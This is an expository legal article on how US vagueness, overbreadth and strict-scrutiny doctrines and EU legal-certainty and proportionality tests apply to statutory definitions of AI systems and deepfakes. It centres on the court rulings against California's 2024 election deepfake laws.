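# Vagueness and overbreadth limits on legal definitions of AI systems and AI-generated content

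## The legal tests: vagueness, overbreadth and their European counterparts

Laws on artificial intelligence attach duties and penalties to defined terms. A legislature that wants to restrict deepfakes (images, sound or video, made or altered digitally, that falsely appear to record a real person or event) has to define which files count. It also has to define which systems are covered if it wants safeguards around AI used in hiring or lending, or around the most capable general models. American states have passed many such laws since 2019, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, which applies in all member states, in 2024. Satirists, platforms and AI companies have challenged several of the American laws in court, and much of the argument has been about the definitions.

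A legal definition determines who has duties under a law and whom the state may punish. If a statute requires developers of "high-risk" systems to test them for discrimination, a firm whose product barely meets the definition must do all the required testing, while a firm whose product narrowly falls outside it need not do any. An unclear definition in a law that restricts speech can also deter people from speaking, because someone who cannot tell whether a joke video counts as a prohibited fake may not post it.

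In the United States, a legal definition can fail for vagueness, when people cannot tell what it covers, or for overbreadth, when its meaning is clear but it covers too much protected speech. The corresponding requirements in the European Union are legal certainty and proportionality. American judges also apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its content. Strict scrutiny is not a rule about definitions, but it often decides the same cases.

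### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. American courts read them to require a minimum of clarity, so a law is void for vagueness if it gives no fair notice of what it forbids or invites arbitrary enforcement. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard account of the reasons in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People can obey a law only if they can tell what it forbids, and a law without standards leaves police officers, judges and juries to make policy case by case, according to their own preferences. The Court added that when a vague law affects speech, people who are unsure of the boundary "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and so avoid saying things they had a right to say.

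In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance both because it gave ordinary people no fair notice of what it prohibited and because it left the police almost unlimited discretion over whom to arrest.

In *Grayned* itself, the Court upheld the ordinance challenged as vague, for reasons useful to anyone drafting an AI law. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people in a demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois. A jury convicted him under a local ordinance that forbade anyone near a school in session to willfully make a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" it. The justices called the question close. "Tends to disturb" troubled them, but the Illinois Supreme Court had already read similar words in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence, so they expected it to limit Rockford's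 ordinance to actual or imminent disruption. The school setting also made the ordinance clearer, since a disturbance can be measured by its effect on lessons. The justices contrasted it with a Cincinnati ordinance, struck down a year earlier, that barred groups from behaving on the sidewalk in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, a word whose meaning depended entirely on the feelings of the passer-by or the officer.

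An imprecise term can survive a vagueness challenge if its context provides a standard for applying it or if a state court has narrowed it. As the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Grayned*, "Condemned to the use of words, we can never expect mathematical certainty." But federal judges cannot narrow a state statute themselves. They can only consider how state courts and agencies have interpreted it, and a new AI statute usually has no such history when the first lawsuit is filed.

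An agency can also create the problem by changing its reading of settled words. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a federal ban on indecent broadcasts. The singer Cher used a single expletive at a televised awards show in 2002, and an episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue* showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in 2003. Under the guidance then in force, the Federal Communications Commission gave weight to whether a broadcast dwelt on such material or repeated it. In 2004 the Commission announced that fleeting instances could count, and it then applied that view to the earlier programs, fining the ABC network and its affiliates nearly $1.24 million. The Court set the orders aside because the broadcasters had not received fair notice. Fox had not been fined, but the Commission's promise not to hold the finding against it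 did not cure the lack of notice, because the Commission kept the legal power to do so.

*Fox* also distinguishes vagueness from difficulty of proof. A rule is vague if it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. It may be very difficult to establish that a voice-cloning program produced a particular recording, but that is a problem of evidence. If it is unclear whether "AI-altered" covers a photograph that a phone sharpened automatically, the uncertainty is about the rule itself.

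### Why some laws get a stricter reading

Judges demand more precision from some statutes than from others. The framework they use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), which concerned a village ordinance requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and novelties, sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it. The participating justices unanimously ruled against the shop.

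The opinion lists the factors that make a court more or less demanding. Economic regulation gets a looser test because its subject is often narrow and because businesses plan ahead, can read the rules first and can ask the regulator to clarify them. Civil penalties require less precision than criminal ones because a mistake has less serious consequences. A scienter requirement, which makes a violation depend on the person's state of mind, can make up for some imprecision. A law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right, however, has to meet a more stringent test, and the justices called this perhaps the most important factor.

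They also said that a judge should first consider overbreadth, meaning whether the law reaches a substantial amount of protected conduct. If it reaches none, a claim that the law is vague in general succeeds only if the law is vague in all its applications, and a challenger whose own conduct plainly falls within the law cannot argue that it is vague for others. Flipside sold "roach clips", a term the trade understood well, and that was nearly enough for it to lose the case. The requirement of vagueness in every application has since weakened. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal sentencing case, the Supreme Court said that a provision can be unconstitutionally vague even if some conduct clearly falls within it. The special treatment of business rules has lasted better.

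A regulator can also clarify a vague economic rule after it is enacted. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the village might still adopt regulations to narrow the ordinance, and that in economic matters such regulations will often sufficiently clarify an uncertain standard. This point comes up often with AI statutes because many of them leave details to an attorney general or an agency.

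Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes the scheme as a series of "blunt categorizations" that set how rigorous the review will be. McCarl (2014) observed that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulations, even those with criminal penalties, and that outside speech cases, successful challenges mostly involve vagrancy laws and status crimes. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held an anti-loitering ordinance invalid on its face. Unlike the drug paraphernalia rule, the ordinance was a criminal law that required no guilty mind, and it restricted the freedom to loiter for innocent purposes.

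For AI laws, this sorting does much to determine whether a vagueness challenge succeeds, even before a court examines the definition. A duty on companies to document a hiring tool looks like economic regulation, so a company that challenges it as vague is at a large disadvantage. A criminal ban on deceptive videos faces the strictest version of the test. The hard cases are laws that are written as product regulation but govern what companies' AI systems may generate or what the companies must disclose.

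### What scienter can and cannot repair

Legislatures often try to save a loose definition by adding a mental element. Whether this works depends on what the person must know or intend. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court found the phrase "marketed for use" clear because a retailer can hardly market something for a purpose without intending that purpose, and the retailer knows its own intentions. The word "willfully" similarly helped clarify the ordinance in *Grayned*, where the prosecution also had to prove that the noise had caused a real disruption.

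In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered a state ban on distributing certain altered media about elections "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. The state argued that the recklessness requirement limited the law's reach. The judge concluded that it made the law harder to follow, because speakers would have to forecast a post's political effect and officials would judge that forecast by their own standards. A mental-state requirement is only as definite as the thing it refers to, which here was a speculative future effect. If the statute had required knowledge that the depicted event never happened, speakers would at least have had a fact to check.

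### Overbreadth

A clear law can still forbid too much. Overbreadth is the free speech rule that a law is invalid as a whole if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones. People confuse it with vagueness, as Flipside did when it called the village ordinance "overbroad" for reaching items with innocent uses. The justices replied that if a court read the ordinance to cover every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes might have some other complaint but could not call the law unclear.

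A vague definition makes a law broader for the purpose of overbreadth analysis. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates* that when judges measure how much speech a law covers, they count the speech it might cover as well as the speech it clearly covers, because speakers avoid both.

A party can challenge a law as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, the party claims that the law is invalid for its own conduct or speech, and if it wins, the law stays in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, the party claims that the law is invalid in general, and normally has to show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid, or that it lacks any plainly legitimate sweep. Overbreadth is unusual because it lowers this bar for speech, and even someone whom the state could lawfully punish may invoke the rights of people who are not in court. This is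 allowed because people whose speech is chilled keep quiet and never become defendants, so someone else has to raise the objection for them.

In *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court required that a law's overbreadth be substantial and called the doctrine "strong medicine". *United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how sparingly the Court now applies it. Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by promising them citizenship through "adult adoption", a route that does not exist. Prosecutors charged him with, among other crimes, encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. His own speech was fraud, which he did not dispute. He argued that the clause's wording would also cover a person who tells an undocumented immigrant to take shelter in a storm, and that the clause was therefore void for everyone, including him.

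Hansen lost by seven votes to two. The majority read "encourage" and "induce" as old criminal-law terms for soliciting or assisting a specific unlawful act, with the intent requirement those terms carry, so the clause did not cover the storm example. It added that the unconstitutional applications must be realistic, "not fanciful", and substantially disproportionate in number to the lawful ones. Hansen could not point to one prosecution for protected expression in 70 years under the clause or its immediate predecessor. The majority's narrow reading depended on the centuries of legal usage behind "induce". "Synthetic media" has almost none, so a judge who wants to save an AI definition in the same way has much less legal usage to draw on.

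A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court explained how courts should do this counting in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large online platforms remove, rank or label users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, brought facial challenges to both laws. One federal appeals court ruled for the platforms and another for the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) reports that the justices vacated both judgments on July 1, 2024, because neither court had considered the full range of what the laws covered.

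NetChoice chose to challenge the law on its face, a decision the Supreme Court warned "comes at a cost". In such a challenge, a court must first determine which activities, by which actors, the law regulates. It then decides which of the law's applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The parties had argued almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but the justices also wanted to know about direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments between friends on Venmo and how Uber works.

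Under this method, a broader law can be easier for the state to defend, provided the extra coverage is not speech. The law in *Hansen* covered smuggling people across the border, which involves little or no expression, and every such case counted as a lawful application. A deepfake law has few applications of that kind, since nearly everything it covers is an image, a recording or a text. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii accepted that argument about Hawaii's law. It also pointed to a definition that included anything created by "digital technology", a term the statute left undefined, and to the state's concession that a private message to one person could be covered.

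Many of these suits begin before the state has prosecuted anyone. A speaker who stays silent out of a well-founded fear of the law can already claim an injury, and can sue without breaking the law first. The judge often rules first on a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends the law during the lawsuit. At that stage the judge is predicting the outcome, not giving a final judgment. *Moody* reached the Supreme Court at the preliminary injunction stage.

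### False speech and strict scrutiny

Under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a state that restricts deepfakes has to show something more than that they are fake. The Supreme Court struck down the federal statute that made it a crime for Xavier Alvarez to lie about holding the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected any general rule that false speech lies outside the First Amendment. They recognized a short list of historic exceptions, among them defamation and fraud, which typically require some actual harm beyond the falsehood. Two more justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground, so the broad statement comes from a plurality, but no majority has adopted the contrary view.

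That "something more" usually has to satisfy strict scrutiny. A law that singles out speech by its topic or message is presumptively invalid and survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Hawaii's law failed this test. The state conceded that the law regulated speech by subject, namely candidates and ballot issues. The judge accepted election integrity as a compelling interest but found that the state had not ruled out less restrictive means, such as public rebuttal, teaching voters to recognize fakes, and its existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's own expert had objected to voter education mainly because it would take more resources, but saving money does not justify restricting speech.

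Strict scrutiny and overbreadth overlap in practice, but a judge applying strict scrutiny asks why the state acted and what else it could have done, while a judge applying overbreadth sorts and weighs the law's applications. A ban on every AI-made picture of a sitting governor would be short, clear and easy to enforce, but it would very likely fail strict scrutiny without the judge having to weigh its applications. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii acknowledged that the case law does not settle whether a court must still do the *Moody* comparison once a content-based law has failed strict scrutiny, and it did the comparison anyway "in an abundance of caution". Federal rulings on California's election deepfake laws address some of the same issues. When a ruling rests on several grounds, the definition may have been only one of the reasons the law failed, and a better definition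 might not have saved it.

The last American question is severability, or whether the rest of a law can stand once an invalid part is removed. State law governs this for state statutes. Courts generally ask whether the remainder can work by itself and whether the legislature would have wanted it alone, and many statutes include a clause saying that the remainder should stay in force. Such a clause helps much more when the defect lies in one disclosure duty or penalty than when it lies in the central definition, because every duty in the statute depends on that definition.

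### The European tests

EU law has no separate doctrines named vagueness and overbreadth. Legal certainty, a general principle developed by the Court of Justice of the European Union, requires that rules be clear and their effects foreseeable to those they bind. Where a rule carries criminal penalties, Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds the principle that there can be no crime without law. Its text bars convicting anyone of an act that was not an offense when committed, and the Court of Justice reads it as also requiring legislation to define offenses and penalties clearly. A law meets this standard if a person can work out from its wording, and if necessary from the courts' interpretation of it, which acts bring liability. Professionals may have to take legal advice to do so, much as the American justices expected of the shop in *Hoffman Estates*.

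Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the counterpart to the American speech tests. It governs limits on all Charter rights, including freedom of expression under Article 11. A limit must be provided for by law (the legality requirement) and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also pursue an aim of general interest or protect the rights of others. Finally, it must be proportionate, which means that it is suitable for its aim, necessary because no milder measure would serve the aim as well, and not excessively burdensome relative to its benefit.

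Necessity looks much like the American search for less restrictive means, but the rest of the analysis differs. A European court does not presume that a rule is invalid because it concerns the content of speech, and it finishes by openly weighing the rule's burden against its benefit, a step that strict scrutiny does not formally contain. That step is not foreign to American law, since the two justices who supplied the narrower ground in *Alvarez* likened their test to proportionality. European judges also tend to interpret a loose provision in line with the Charter before they consider annulling it. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so courts would instead test a purely national deepfake offense against the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

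### One clause under every test

Suppose an American state enacts the clause "no person shall publish AI-altered content likely to mislead the public", with a criminal fine for violations. Most parts of this hypothetical clause resemble language in real bills.

The clause's scope comes first because every other test depends on it. "Content" includes text, so the clause can cover an essay that a language model has edited. "AI-altered" clearly covers a face swapped into a video, but many other cases are borderline because ordinary phones and editing programs now use machine learning to sharpen, crop and translate. A photograph brightened by such software and posted under the wrong date is arguably AI-altered content that misleads, since the clause does not require the alteration to cause the deception. The clause also does not require the content to show a real person, and it has no exception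 for satire, fiction or a news report that displays a fake to expose it.

"AI-altered" is the lesser fair-notice problem, because a definition or an agency rule could list the techniques that count and exclude routine editing. "Likely to mislead the public" is harder to fix because it does not specify what the state must prove. A publisher cannot tell how many people must be misled, whether careless viewers count as well as careful ones, or whether the falsehood must be material. Those gaps also create a risk of arbitrary enforcement. The text would not constrain a prosecutor who considered an opponent's campaign video misleading and an ally's merely spirited, much as in the Cincinnati case about "annoying" behavior. Because the law is criminal and concerns speech, the looser vagueness test for business rules does not apply.

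Yet almost the same phrase has worked for decades in consumer protection law, even though it can fail in a general ban on publishing. The Federal Trade Commission treats a commercial practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably under the circumstances about something material to their choices. That standard defines the audience, assumes a reasonable consumer and concerns a purchase. Overbreadth doctrine does not apply to commercial speech, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If the state confined its clause to advertisements for goods and services, most of the objections would become manageable.

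How much a scienter requirement would help depends on its wording. "Knowingly publish AI-altered content" would protect a person who shares a fake believing it is real, but it would leave "likely to mislead" as uncertain as before. "In reckless disregard of the risk of misleading the public" would repeat Hawaii's mistake. "With intent to make viewers believe that a real person did or said what that person did not" is better, because speakers know what they are trying to do and the phrase specifies the false belief. On paper, it would not cover a satirist who wants the audience to get the joke, though some satirists might still worry about how a jury would infer intent.

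The original clause looks weakest on overbreadth. A judge would find it lawful to apply the clause to cloned voices used to extract money, defamatory videos and deceptive advertising, but not to unlabeled parody, political exaggeration, dramatized history or honest mistakes by people who used an AI tool. The latter examples are realistic, as *Hansen* requires, and people post such things every day. The state would answer that scams are numerous too, and after *Moody* a court should take that seriously instead of counting only the sympathetic cases. But fraud and defamation are already illegal, and the additional speech the clause covers is mostly speech that misleads without the kinds of harm those laws require.

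Whether content misleads depends on what it conveys, so a court would probably treat the clause as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. "Keeping the public from being misled" would be too general an interest to pass that test, because after *Alvarez* the state cannot simply treat falsehood itself as the harm. The state could name a narrower interest, such as protecting voters from false information about polling places, but the clause would then restrict far more speech than that interest requires. A legislature that wrote a narrower law would still have to explain why rebuttal or existing offenses would not be enough.

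The effect of a successful challenge depends on whether it is as-applied or facial. A fraudster who brings an as-applied challenge loses, and a parodist who brings one should win, but only for that parodist's own videos. A successful facial challenge prevents prosecutors from enforcing the clause against anyone, including real scammers. A court cannot save the clause by severing "likely to mislead", because that would leave a ban on publishing any AI-altered content, and it has no authority to add the words that the legislature left out.

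If the same sentence were in an EU regulation, the tests would come in a different order. The same gaps would count against it under legal certainty, though the Court of Justice could fill some of them by interpretation, for instance by reading "the public" as the average, reasonably attentive person it already uses in consumer law. If the regulation imposed a criminal or similarly punitive fine, Article 49 would limit how far a court could interpret the sentence against a defendant, because the interpretation must have been foreseeable when the defendant published. Under Article 52(1), preventing deception would easily pass as an aim, and a ban is at least suitable for reducing deception. The ban would probably fail the necessity test, because a duty to label altered content would often work as well and silence far less speech. If it passed, a court would still have to weigh the satirist's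 loss against the public's gain.

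## California's election deepfake laws

California's two election deepfake laws of 2024 were much narrower than that hypothetical clause. They covered recordings and images but not text, only subjects connected with elections, and only the months around a vote. A federal judge in Sacramento, John Mendez, nonetheless blocked both in August 2025. He held that one of them, AB 2839, violated the right to free speech and was void for vagueness. The other, AB 2655, failed because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects online platforms, and he never decided whether its definitions were clear enough. (AB stands for "assembly bill".)

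### The Harris video and the two laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy under the name Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice calls the candidate "a deep state puppet" who carefully hides her incompetence. The title contained the word "parody". Elon Musk reposted the video on X the same day, and it gained more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks to make it so, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written on behalf of Kohls and several other challengers. Newsom signed both laws on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day.

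AB 2839 applied to anyone who distributed "materially deceptive" content. The law defined this as audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified by digital means so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it showed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quotes this definition in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

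Content that met the definition created liability only if it was likely to cause a specified harm and the distributor acted knowingly and "with malice". If it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, it had to be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". If it showed an elected official, an elections official, or an object such as a ballot or voting machine, it had to be "reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence" in an election's outcome. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and, except for depictions of candidates, for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received the content could seek damages, even from a person who had only republished it. Candidates could post fakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, but only with a prescribed label.

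AB 2655 put duties on platforms with at least a million users in California, under a nearly identical definition. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed by the company that runs X, describes them. A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report suspected fakes and had to answer each report within 36 hours. If the content met the definition and the same harm standards, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report. Outside the 120-day period, and for some advertisements, it had to attach a label instead, stating that the item "has been manipulated and is not authentic". Candidates, officials and government lawyers could ask a court to order compliance, but nobody could sue a platform for removing too much. AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but defined neither word.

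### The first injunction

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, two weeks after Kohls sued. In this first *Kohls v. Bonta* ruling, he weighed the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional ones, as the Supreme Court had required in *Moody* three months earlier. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that it reached far beyond defamation, because it required no actual harm and almost any altered content could strike someone as harmful.

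One of his examples was an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout, which he thought someone could accuse of undermining confidence in an election result. That seems to overstate the law, which required a depiction of an official or voting property. His main point did not depend on this example, since the law plainly covered political parody like Kohls's.

The free speech claims were enough for a preliminary injunction, so Mendez did not decide the vagueness claim. He remarked, however, that the provisions on electoral prospects and confidence lacked any objective measure. He also wrote that a labeling requirement might be constitutional if the legislature tailored it narrowly. He left one labeling rule, for audio recordings, in force.

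### AB 2655 and the federal protection for platforms

By the summer of 2025, Mendez was hearing several consolidated cases, with X Corp., the video site Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and California lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert as additional plaintiffs. He ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, basing his decision on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 federal statute bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws.

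According to X Corp., the only disputed question in the ruling was whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. Mendez reasoned that removing posts is something publishers do, so a law that imposes liability for leaving a post up treats the platform as that post's publisher. He likened adding a label to editing. He invalidated the reporting system along with the removal and labeling requirements because it existed only to support them. He also held that the reporting duty conflicted with a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

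California's main reply, repeated on appeal, is that the law left platforms no editorial choice, because they had to remove or label anything within the definition. That is hard to reconcile with the text. A reviewer who received a report still had to decide whether a reasonable person would take the video as authentic and whether it was likely to harm a candidate, and a wrong decision could lead to a lawsuit. California also argues that platforms had to act only on reports and did not have to search for fakes. This is mostly right, but one clause required platforms to find and remove copies of material they had already taken down.

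AB 2655 would have failed even with better definitions, because requiring a platform to remove fakes treats it as a publisher, however precisely the law defines them. The legislature had some warning of this. Alliance Defending Freedom notes that the original bill contained a sentence preserving platforms' rights under Section 230, and that lawmakers deleted it about five weeks later.

Mendez did discuss the definitions when he considered what harm the platforms would suffer without an injunction. He found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. The statute did not define "elected official", and the term might cover several hundred thousand people nationwide. No platform could know everything they had all said. Those findings would help a challenger who argued that the law was vague or overbroad, but Mendez did not rule on either claim. His judgment of August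 20 barred the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X Corp. and Rumble. California then agreed with the remaining plaintiffs not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 covers, and the judge left their constitutional claims undecided.

### California's defense of AB 2839

Section 230 does not protect people who make their own videos, so the challenge to AB 2839 had to be decided on constitutional grounds. California argued that the law punished the kind of falsehood that American law has always allowed people to sue over, not that the state may punish any false statement. Like defamation, the law concerned a false portrayal of a real person, likely harm and a guilty state of mind. Like fraud, it concerned deliberate deception meant to change what people do, in this case whether or how they vote.

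The definition strengthened this argument because a cartoon, an insult or an obvious joke does not look like an authentic recording. The law also did not cover written text. Anyone could still say in their own words that Harris was incompetent, but they could not present it as her own admission in a convincing copy of her voice. California also had a recent example in the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge New Hampshire voters to stay away from the 2024 primary. The state's expert testified that people remember political deepfakes and that the fakes spread too fast for a government to correct them.

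The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and against using another person's likeness without permission. In some ways this comparison is better than either of the state's. The wrong in an impersonation case is the false attribution, so the court has to decide only whether the person said the words, not whether the words are true. That partly answers the fear that the state will become the judge of political truth. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Alvarez* also treat impersonation laws as generally acceptable. But the group conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than the laws it was compared to.

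Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that election integrity is a compelling interest and that deepfakes threaten it, but he rejected the analogies to defamation and fraud. He explained that AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and included harm to electoral prospects, which defamation law does not recognize. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury, and AB 2839 required neither. This distinction is incomplete, because federal criminal law punishes a scheme to defraud even if nobody believed the lie. But the scheme must aim to take money or property, which misleading a voter usually doesn't do.

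Mendez considered who could sue the most significant difference between AB 2839 and the older laws. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation suffered, but AB 2839 let every recipient of a video sue, including the candidate's most hostile or most devoted followers. He thought this created a real risk of malicious lawsuits. The legislature could fix this problem without changing the definition.

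### Strict scrutiny

Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied because AB 2839 singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting. Mendez found that the law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not flattering ones. The law's text is less clear on this than he suggests, since it refers to harm to "a candidate", and in a two-person race a fake that helps one candidate probably hurts the other. He also objected to the gentler rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who posted about themselves.

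The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California listed several. The state could fund public education or encourage fact-checking, and the plaintiffs' expert gave evidence that crowd-written notes on X already work at scale. Victims could sue under existing defamation, privacy and copyright law. The legislature could also limit the statute to lies that actually intimidate voters or keep them from voting, or to checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or it could allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue. None of these alternatives requires a new definition of a deepfake.

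The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that fact-checking is adequate. California's expert said that fakes spread faster than corrections, and evidence that platforms have adopted correction tools does not show whether corrections reach voters in time. However, the state had the burden of proof, and Mendez found that it had not explored the alternatives before choosing a ban. The extent of the threat is also disputed. Mendez counted the Biden robocalls among deepfakes that had deceived voters, while Alliance Defending Freedom maintains in the AB 2655 appeal that California has not identified a single voter who was actually deceived.

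California asked the judge to weigh the law's valid applications against its invalid ones, as *Moody* requires, but this time he largely declined. Relying on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision on offensive trademarks, he reasoned that a viewpoint-discriminatory law discriminates every time the state applies it, so lawful applications cannot save it. He added briefly that the unconstitutional applications would regularly outweigh the others anyway. Overbreadth therefore mattered much less in the final judgment on AB 2839 than it had in the preliminary one.

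### Why the harm standard was vague

The vagueness ruling concerns the two harm standards. Content had to be "reasonably likely" either to hurt a candidate's reputation or electoral chances, or to weaken confidence in the result on false grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that both standards depend on value judgments, because a video's effect depends on who watches it.

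Mendez's example is a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. Supporters who favor those policies may like the candidate more, and other voters may be put off. Whether the video harms the candidate's prospects overall depends on how many people of each kind see it, how strongly they react and whether they vote, none of which the person posting it can know. Rickert, in a similar situation, held back from posting AI-made images of Donald Trump under arrest because of AB 2655, which used the same harm standard. Such images might damage Trump with some voters and rally others.

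The word "reasonably" does not solve this problem, because it indicates how probable the harm must be without defining the harm. A video might lose a candidate ten votes and win eight, or reduce support in one county and bring in donations from another. Mendez cited an appeals court's observation that a ban on practices "likely to harm" is vague partly because it sets no threshold for the harm. In *Grayned*, a court could measure a noisy demonstration by its effect on the lessons next door, but nobody can trace an election's result to a single video.

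The scienter requirement did not help either. In the law of political speech, "malice" usually means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Kohls knew that Harris had never spoken the words in his video, but he had no comparable way of knowing whether they would lose her votes. The uncertainty also invited abuse because any recipient could sue, so partisans with a stake in the answer would often decide what counted as harm.

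This reasoning is more convincing for electoral prospects than for reputation. Juries in defamation cases regularly decide whether a false statement would damage a person's reputation, and when audiences are divided, courts ask whether a substantial and respectable group would think less of the person. Mendez treated the two kinds of harm together, although most of his reasons apply only to electoral prospects. A statute limited to reputation would face a weaker vagueness objection, at least if it also borrowed the rest of defamation law.

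At oral argument, Mendez asked California's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, and the lawyer took no position. Mendez gave this considerable weight because the video had prompted the lawsuit. He acknowledged that every law has borderline cases, but concluded that if the state could not classify this video, the law's scope was too unclear for it to stand.

The lawyer's silence is weaker evidence of vagueness than it seems, because either answer would have damaged the state's case. Answering yes would have conceded that the law prohibited a political joke with "parody" in its title, while no would have been awkward after the governor's promise and the state's own 2024 brief, which had argued that a voter could have thought the video was real. Lawyers avoid such questions even when a statute is clear. Still, a satirist deciding whether to post faces the same question with less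 legal help, and Kohls could not get an answer from the office that would enforce the law.

### The definition of the media itself

Mendez did not hold that the "reasonable person" definition was vague. Under that definition, a creator can watch a finished video and judge whether an ordinary viewer would take it for a real recording. The answer may be debatable, but it depends on the video and, unlike the harm standard, does not require a forecast of an election. Courts also use a "reasonable person" test in many other areas of law.

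The objection to the definition was that it covered too much. California argued that the definition excluded parody, because a parody does not pass itself off as an authentic record. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California answered that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the law did not require anyone to be fooled, only that the content look authentic in some respect. Since parody works by imitation, a great deal of it would meet that test. On this reading, the definition is clear enough to apply but covers protected speech.

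The two parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile. Mendez wrote that the plaintiffs' own videos would violate AB 2839 because they used cloned voices, showed politicians saying things they had not said, and lacked the label. A few pages later he wrote that no one could neatly place the Harris video inside or outside the law. The best reading is that the video met the law's definition of the media it covers, but its effect on Harris's prospects could not be known. Mendez did not explain this, however, and he left the harm requirement out of the earlier passage.

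Some evidence also suggests that the definition is less settled than Mendez's reading makes it appear. According to X Corp., the exchange at oral argument was about whether the Harris video was "materially deceptive content" at all, and the state answered that one could argue it either way. The doubt is understandable because the voice sounds authentic but the script is absurd, and the statute does not specify whether the reasonable person judges the voice alone or the whole performance.

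Ordinary editing raises a different difficulty. In August 2024 a Harris campaign account posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The words were real, but the clip stopped just before Vance added that this did not apply to him or Trump. Whether a trimmed recording "falsely" appears to be an authentic record depends on whether the record is the five seconds or the full statement. A more detailed definition could answer that question.

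### The parody label and severability

California cited the exemption for satire and parody as evidence that AB 2839 did not restrict comedians. To qualify, a creator had to add the words "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest in the video. Kohls said that a label that size would fill the whole frame of the Harris video. The exemption also undercut the state's claim that parody fell outside the law's definition, since parody would then not have needed an exemption.

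The First Amendment restricts rules that compel speech much as it restricts bans on speech. Courts are less strict in reviewing requirements to disclose who paid for a campaign advertisement, and California compared the label to those disclosures. In its final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the comparison because the label would intrude on a creative work, and it applied strict scrutiny. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The label's size made the case easy to decide, and he noted that an appeals court had already struck down a health warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement.

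The state then asked Mendez to sever the font-size rule and keep the rest of the safe harbor. But the ban itself had failed strict scrutiny, and without it the safe harbor would have required labels only on satire, not on fakes made in earnest. He held that such a rule could not serve the state's interest in fair elections.

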